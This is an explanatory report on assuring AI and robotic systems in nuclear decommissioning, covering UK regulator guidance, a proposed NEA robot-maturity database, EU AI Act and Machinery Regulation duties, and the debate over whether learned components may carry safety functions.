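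ONR says that good practice for AI in the nuclear sector is still emerging, so the first applicants will have few precedents to follow. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes a new ONR policy that lets inspectors draw on codes of practice, published guidance and international sources. The policy also stresses that the law does not prescribe "relevant good practice". ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. It expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026).

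Other bodies give similar advice in more general terms. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that a joint paper by the British, American and Canadian regulators considers how to manage AI according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A 2021 white paper on autonomous systems in hazardous environments, which Anderson and Dennis build on, includes the principle that autonomous components should be as transparent and verifiable as possible.

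Researchers and regulators have also been discussing the evidence directly. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* reports on a September 2024 workshop in Manchester about assuring the safety of robots from the start of development. The University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes a project that demonstrated its safety work on a robotic arm to regulators and industry. The Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo), a British nuclear research partnership, funded the project.

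### The Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmarking plan

Evidence from other sites would make safety cases easier to write, but little of it is available. The Nuclear Energy Agency's experts found that manufacturers describe a robot's load and reach but not the nuclear setting where it is used, while project reports focus on successes. The experts propose a shared database that rates robots by task.

The database would have four groups of tasks: measurement and mapping, dismantling, waste handling, and maintenance. A supplier would submit evidence for each task its robot can do. Independent experts would rate the robot's maturity for that task, and the supplier could reply before publication. The ratings depend on whether someone has demonstrated the robot for that task, or has used it extensively and made the lessons available to others. An arm with a long record of hot cutting under water might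 therefore get a low rating for cutting with a disc in a cramped, dry room.

The agency gives an example of how much the site can matter. A project plans to do 80% of its cutting with a plasma torch and 20% with a disc. The old building's ventilation turns out to be too weak for hot cutting, so the robot has to do all the cutting with the disc. It then needs more maintenance, which exposes workers to more radiation and raises the cost.

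The database is still a proposal. The agency expected to spend two to three years gathering data and to begin testing in about four years. A maturity rating would not replace a reliability figure, because "extensively used" could describe a robot that fails every 20 hours or one that fails every 2,000. Suppliers should therefore have to submit hours of use and numbers of failures as well.

### Duties under EU law

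A supplier who sells the same robot in France must comply with EU product law, although a waste store in England need not. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system and its surroundings. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans, which engineers consider part of resilience, as ways to achieve robustness. It sets no numerical level, but suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

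As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act covers AI used as a safety component of a machine if the machine needs an outside assessment. Its duties for such products were to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so suppliers should check the amended text before relying on either date.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly includes a component that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it includes a network that engineers train once and then freeze. The regulation exempts machinery for nuclear installations where compliance could undermine nuclear safety, so a robot for a French waste store may fall partly under nuclear rules instead.

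### Whether learned components may carry safety functions

A safety function is an action that prevents or limits a hazard, such as cutting power to the motors before a collision. Engineers disagree about whether a learned component should ever perform one.

Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software, mainly because nobody can fully specify what the component should do. If engineers could write down the right answer for every input, they would do better to program it conventionally. Without such a specification, they have no clear definition of a failure, and tests can cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Anderson and Dennis likewise consider it infeasible to make a safety claim for a learned image classifier. On this view, the safety case has to be based on the rest of the system. Adelard would limit fully autonomous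 AI to uses with no safety significance or to places where something else, such as an enclosed space, bounds its behaviour.

The case for allowing learned software starts from hazards that a simple guard cannot recognise. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes a robot arm in a glovebox, with fixed software limits that keep the arm away from the window. If the arm picks up a long tool, the tool can hit the window without the arm exceeding those limits. A vision system could model the tool and block only the dangerous movements, even when a person is steering. It would let the arm hold the tool parallel to the window but not turn it towards the glass. Such a system need not be learned, but engineers usually choose learned software for tasks like recognising unfamiliar tools.

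ONR does not rule out this approach. It finds that a component trained for a single task and then frozen can be easier to validate than general-purpose AI. It also sees signs that a suitable overall design may make it possible to show that some systems containing AI are adequately safe. Adelard also accepts that the benefits of AI may sometimes outweigh the risks it adds, provided that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

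Much of the disagreement is about which alternative to judge the learned component against. It seems poor compared with a relay or a well-specified program, but for the long tool in the glovebox, the alternative may be no automatic protection. Suppose an arm would hit the window once in 1,000 jobs, and a learned system prevents nine in ten of these collisions, leaving one in 10,000 jobs. If the site can accept only one in 100,000, it still needs a stronger window or a shield, but the learned system has removed most of the risk that either would otherwise have to cover.

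This supports using a learned component as an extra layer if it can restrict movement but not override another guard, and if operators drive as carefully as they would without it. Adelard warns that people tend to rely too much on AI that usually works.

The amount of test evidence needed also depends on the detection rate claimed. The target in ONR's weld-inspection case is the current industry standard, which is to detect 90% of serious flaws with 95% confidence. A learned detector could demonstrate this by finding all 29 flaws in a test set of 29 independent flaws. Demonstrating a 99.99% detection rate at the same confidence would require finding about 30,000 without a miss.
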